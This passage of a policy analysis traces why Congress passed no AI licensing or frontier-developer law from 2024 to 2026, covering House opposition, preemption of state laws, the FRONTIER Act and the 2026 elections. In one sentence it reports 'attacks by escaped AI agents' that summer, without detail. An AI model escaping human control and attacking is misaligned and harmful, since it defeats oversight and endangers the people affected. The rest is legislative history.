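Any Senate bill would also have needed to pass the Republican-controlled House. In June 2024, Majority Leader Steve Scalise met committee chairs and other Republicans to discuss AI. Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024) cited an anonymous person in the room who said House Republicans would not support bills that created agencies, required licences or placed "burdens on new developers". Representative Jay Obernolte told Fox News that Scalise had been "making it clear where he is" on universal licensing and new agencies. The person in the room said Republicans also opposed bills that funded research and development, which would have ruled out the roadmap's largest request.

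Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu co-chaired a House task force on AI that Speaker Mike Johnson had launched in February. Its 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats spoke to more than 100 experts and published a 253-page report on 17 December. Obernolte said the United States shouldn't create a "brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement" for AI, as quoted in The Hill. He thought existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, knew enough to handle AI in their own fields.

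The House AI report didn't endorse specific bills because members disagreed over wording, according to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024). Obernolte wasn't worried, saying, "We think we've got some runway."

Obernolte's argument is stronger against a general licence than against a narrow one. The Food and Drug Administration can judge an AI tool that reads X-rays, but no comparable regulator approves general-purpose models that might help someone attack a power grid. S. 5616 would have needed a new office, but its review would have covered very few models. Obernolte himself later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create an under secretary to oversee large developers.

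### Fifteen days for S. 5616

The Romney group introduced its bill on 19 December 2024, two days after the task force's report. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee that day, and Congress Docket lists no further action. The Congress ended 15 days later, on 3 January 2025, so the sponsors would have had to get the bill through both chambers over Christmas and New Year. The House majority leader also opposed new agencies.

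The November elections had also given Republicans control of the White House and both chambers from January. Axios reported that there was little incentive to finish any AI legislation before then.

Romney doesn't seem to have expected the bill to pass that month. In the announcement from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, he said he hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. He said the group had spent several months turning its framework into legislation, but didn't explain why it introduced the bill so late, seven months after comments on the framework had closed. Romney retired in January, but the other four sponsors remained in the Senate and could have reintroduced the bill.

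### Documented obstacles

Of the explanations for why no bill passed, Republican opposition in the House has the most direct evidence. Six months before S. 5616 was introduced, House leaders were telling colleagues they wouldn't accept new agencies or licences. The bill no longer required a licence, but it still needed a new office. Unless those leaders had changed their minds, it couldn't have passed the House, even if it had passed the Senate.

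Committees had no licensing bill to send to the floor, which is just as well documented. But S. 3312 failed even though it had a text from November 2023, committee approval and a sponsor who was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Writing a licensing bill sooner would have allowed a vote but would not have made passage likely.

Schumer's process also took up much of the available time. The roadmap came eight months after the first forum, and the Commerce Committee voted eleven weeks after that. Schumer had said the forums would "supercharge" the committees' work. In late November 2023, he was still promising AI legislation in "months, not days, not years", with AI in elections among his highest priorities.

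It is less clear that the forums prevented a licensing law. Committees could write bills during the forums, and Thune and Klobuchar did. There is also little reason to think Schumer would have chosen licensing if he had moved faster, since he ended the risk forum without mentioning it.

### Explanations with less evidence

Most bills fail, whatever they propose. Members introduced more than 100 AI bills in the 118th Congress, and most didn't become law, according to The Hill. The Future of AI Innovation Act failed even though it had sponsors from both parties, support from leading AI companies and committee approval by voice vote. The failure of a more controversial bill with only 15 days to pass therefore needs little special explanation. But this comparison can't show whether a licensing bill would have passed if its sponsors had introduced it a year earlier.

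Committee jurisdiction may have made a licensing bill harder to write. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee, but when they introduced their testing bill in 2025, the Senate sent it to Commerce. A licensing bill in 2023 might have gone there too, and another chair would then have decided whether it advanced. At the task force's press conference, Representative Bill Foster blamed jurisdiction for holding up a popular proposal on visas for foreign students. But nobody seems to have made the same complaint about AI licensing, and S. 5616 reached its committee within a day.

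The evidence on industry lobbying is mixed. Altman asked senators for a licensing requirement in May 2023, and that September Microsoft's Brad Smith called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk situations, as Quartz reported. Their companies later supported a bill on voluntary guidelines, but this doesn't prove that they had turned against compulsory rules. Other businesses preferred a lighter approach from the start. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* said that the task force's findings closely matched the Chamber's call for rules specific to each sector.

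Companies had access to senators. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society, according to Miller. How much influence this access gave companies can't be determined from spending figures, because federal lobbying disclosures list a client's total spending and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill or which side it took.

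There is better evidence of concern about small companies. House Republicans objected to burdens on new developers, and Cruz distrusted the large companies that were asking for regulation. The R Street Institute, in *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, predicted that proposals like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework wouldn't win wide support, partly because many innovators would oppose them. These objections reached people with the power to block a bill. But Cruz and the House Republicans disliked regulation of AI more generally, so they might not have supported even a licence with generous exemptions for start-ups.

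Concern about protecting open models was also strong at the forums. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, accepted that AI posed future security risks but called it a "red herring" to blame open source for them. After the risk forum, Schumer suggested in a statement that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer. A licence restricting the release of model weights might therefore have lost some support among Democrats, though there was no vote to test this.

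The least supported explanation is that Congress relied on Biden's October 2023 executive order, which already required some reports from developers. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, who took part in a forum on high-impact uses of AI two days after Biden signed the order, told Miller that it hadn't affected the discussion at all. House Republicans opposed the order, so they had no reason to depend on it. In a November 2023 speech, Thune warned that a new administration could easily reverse an executive order and said Congress should pass a bipartisan law instead (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023). Some Democrats may have felt less urgency while their own president's administration was collecting reports, but that is a guess.

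## Why no bill has passed in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, House Republicans objected to AI bills that would create licences or new agencies. From the spring of 2025, Congress argued mainly about state AI laws, which many companies and Republicans wanted it to preempt, or override. States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Most had little to do with frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois each passed a law on frontier developers.

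These state laws changed what a developer could gain from a federal bill. In 2023, a developer that helped defeat a licensing bill could expect to face no frontier rules. By 2026, it would have to follow the state laws even if it defeated such a bill, so a federal bill that preempted them might be worth supporting.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to that year's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing laws on AI systems and automated decision-making, according to MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*. The moratorium offered essentially no federal rules to replace those state laws.

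The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, so they didn't need Democratic votes. But on 1 July 2025, during an all-night session of votes on amendments, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. They passed the rest of the bill at noon by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to *AI Legislative Update* (2025).

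Fewer senators probably opposed preemption itself than the margin suggests. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. The White House's attempt to put the ban into the annual defence bill also failed, according to Trahan (2026), an opponent of the moratorium, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

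After these two failures, supporters of preemption had few ways to pass it without Democrats. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans were several short. Supporters would have to offer Democrats something in return for their votes, and the obvious offer was federal regulation of frontier developers.

### Pressure on states without a new law

President Trump first tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

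Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order couldn't cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and Congress had not passed one on frontier AI.

A state might still weaken its law before any court ruled. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced legislators, though businesses in the state could have wanted the change anyway.

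In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the Commission had no power to preempt state laws.

On 20 March 2026, the White House also published legislative recommendations asking Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard". Law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), says the recommendations combined broad preemption of state AI laws with a light-touch approach that relied on existing agencies. A new office to register or license developers would not fit easily with that approach.

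Senator Marsha Blackburn offered a different exchange in December 2025. The bill she outlined would write Trump's order into law and create "one rulebook for artificial intelligence", but she objected to "AI amnesty" and wanted federal protections for groups including children and creators (Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Her later draft included the compulsory testing programme from S. 2938. Manatt, another law firm, considered the draft unlikely to advance in that form (*Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*).

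### The exchange in the June 2026 draft

Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. He then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, 2026). Lori Trahan eventually agreed. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her.

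Their June discussion draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Roll Call pointed out that the text didn't distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

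Bullock expected courts to read the clause broadly. For example, a state might require companies that operate chatbots to prevent sexual conversations with children. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a judge might decide that the law really regulated development rather than operation. Bullock cites a case about California's ban on selling certain pig meat. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't let states regulate in that way.

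The draft could therefore override laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Bullock thought it would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more worried about laws that states hadn't yet written, because three years is a long time in AI and Congress might not replace a weak federal rule when the risks grew. He called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

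Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar objection more bluntly, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the clause. Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democratic commission that had rejected the draft, said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party.

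Not all Republicans supported preemption either. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who schedules House votes, supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, for an AI bill rather than to Obernolte. The clause had done the sponsors a lot of political harm without winning Scalise's support for their bill.

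### The case for one national rule

Companies complain that differing state laws are hard to follow. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone. Some supporters of preemption also argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Trahan responds that California's frontier law took effect in January 2026 and leading AI companies are still based there. This is weak evidence, because the law is less than a year old and, by Bullock's account, requires very little of companies.

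Bullock criticizes the draft but supports federal rules because he thinks states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. Illinois, for instance, requires audits but lets developers pay auditors of their choice and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. Auditors might then compete for business by being lenient. California's law lets xAI comply by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. A federal department with power to set minimum standards could address both problems.

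That is a good reason for Congress to pass a federal law, but not necessarily to override state laws. Congress often sets a national minimum and lets states go further. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws does support overriding them, and it is strongest where state and federal law require nearly the same report. Bullock accepted this, saying that replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subject would be "a very reasonable compromise".

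### The narrower clause in H.R. 9925

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, came much closer to that compromise. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves general laws, protections for children, rules for companies that use AI, and states' decisions about which AI to buy.

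The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June clause, now backed the bill, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

ARI still objected because the new clause had no end date, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. The clause would also take effect immediately, while the private assessors meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish. ARI thought the wording might also let courts apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

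The sponsors had also dropped most of the proposed funding. In June they had sought $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing office, which currently receives $15 million, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026). Without that money, ARI's complaint about timing is more serious, because a poorly funded office would take longer to license assessors.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Federal rules in exchange |
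|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | Laws on AI systems and automated decisions | Ten years | Essentially none |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, with $100 million a year for CAISI |
| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | No end date | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, a register and emergency orders, with registration fees only |

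Preemption can't be the only reason federal bills stalled. H.R. 8094, the Beyer bill on public reports about models, doesn't override any state law, and it has gone no further than H.R. 9925.

### Committees, the House floor and the defence bill

S. 2938 is still in the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiScan lists no action on H.R. 9925 since its referral to two House committees in July 2026. Saxena reported that none of the eleven AI bills House committees approved that summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

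Concern about AI was growing quickly by then, after the announcement of Mythos and the summer's attacks by escaped AI agents. But the people who decide what Congress votes on were not persuaded that legislation was needed. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and written that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

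John Thune now led the Senate and could schedule a vote on almost any bill. He and Amy Klobuchar were working on a successor to S. 3312, their certification bill, but they hadn't released the new bill and he wasn't sure it would get "any traction". Ted Cruz, whose committee had S. 2938, was helping with the Thune–Klobuchar bill instead. He said a committee vote on AI depended on bipartisan agreement. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wasn't part of the negotiations and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

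Other senators kept proposing bills. John Kennedy planned one requiring an AI "kill switch", but senators said that his bill, Hawley's bill and the Sanders ban were all stalled, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The number of bills may have made agreement harder, since each sponsor had a reason to hold out for their own. But even a single agreed bill would have had trouble passing, because Johnson and Trump were opposed.

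The House took up one AI issue that week, a bill to protect residents from the cost of powering data centres (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). It passed the bill on 16 September. By 18 September, members had left Washington until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). The September markup that Suhas Subramanyam wanted for the FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have taken place.

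The remaining option was to attach H.R. 9925 or S. 2938 to the annual defence bill, but no sponsor appears to have done so by early December 2026. In late November, the dispute over AI in the defence bill concerned export controls and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

### The November 2026 elections

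Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). However, the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter who gave that answer might be angry about electricity bills and have no opinion on registering AI developers.

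The result gave Democrats less reason to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules. Trahan had accepted preemption while Republicans controlled Congress, when she said strong transparency rules "felt like the best we could hope for". With Democrats about to control the House agenda, she no longer needed Obernolte's agreement to get a bill to the floor.

On 19 November she proposed what she called "floor preemption" for the revised FRONTIER Act, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The SAFE AI Act outline, released the same day, took a similar position. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to Jacobs's office. ARI and other groups had asked senators for the same approach in their September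 letter.

A federal minimum would satisfy much of the opposition to the June draft, but it would give companies less of what they wanted, because a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law as well as the federal one. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter. For example, New York might require fewer reports than the federal office but impose larger fines, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that made its law stricter.

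Both November proposals still need Republican votes. According to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act suggests that some Republicans will accept a federal minimum, but she is one House member, and Obernolte hadn't joined Trahan's revised bill by early December.

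### A dispute over a Senate AI committee

Democratic senators were also arguing about who should write their AI legislation. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado revived the idea in his 19 November letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He also asked them for a plan for AI regulation on their first day, including outside testing of models.

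Van Hollen responded four days later by proposing a joint committee of both chambers. He said he would also advance existing bipartisan bills and have the current committees oversee the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His priorities included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

A new committee could combine work now spread across Commerce, Judiciary and other panels. But a select committee can send bills to the floor only if the Senate gives it that power, and the chairs of existing committees rarely want to give up their own. Hickenlooper said only that the new committee could "complement" the others. If it holds hearings and writes reports while Commerce keeps control of the bills, it might delay legislation as the AI Insight Forums did.

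Hickok and Rotenberg argued that Schumer's closed meetings in 2023 were a serious mistake, and they wanted the next leader to debate AI policy in public.

### The president's veto

Any bill the new Congress passes will go to Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. He doesn't seem to have explicitly threatened to veto the FRONTIER Act or its rivals, but he has opposed congressional restrictions on American AI companies. In September he said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies.

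The president's position isn't entirely fixed. He asked Congress for an AI law in March, and his administration later forced Anthropic to restrict its models. Bullock argued that this episode showed why officials need proper legal powers and companies need a fair procedure. The president might sign a bill that gave his Commerce Department those powers, especially if it also limited state laws. The November proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so they offer him less than H.R. 9925 did.

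Democrats couldn't override a veto alone. If every member voted, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join a united group of 56. Public opinion might help. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But people who support guardrails in general may still disagree about a particular bill.

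S. 2938, H.R. 9925 and every other pending bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then choose the House committee chairs, who decide whether any reintroduced bills get a hearing.
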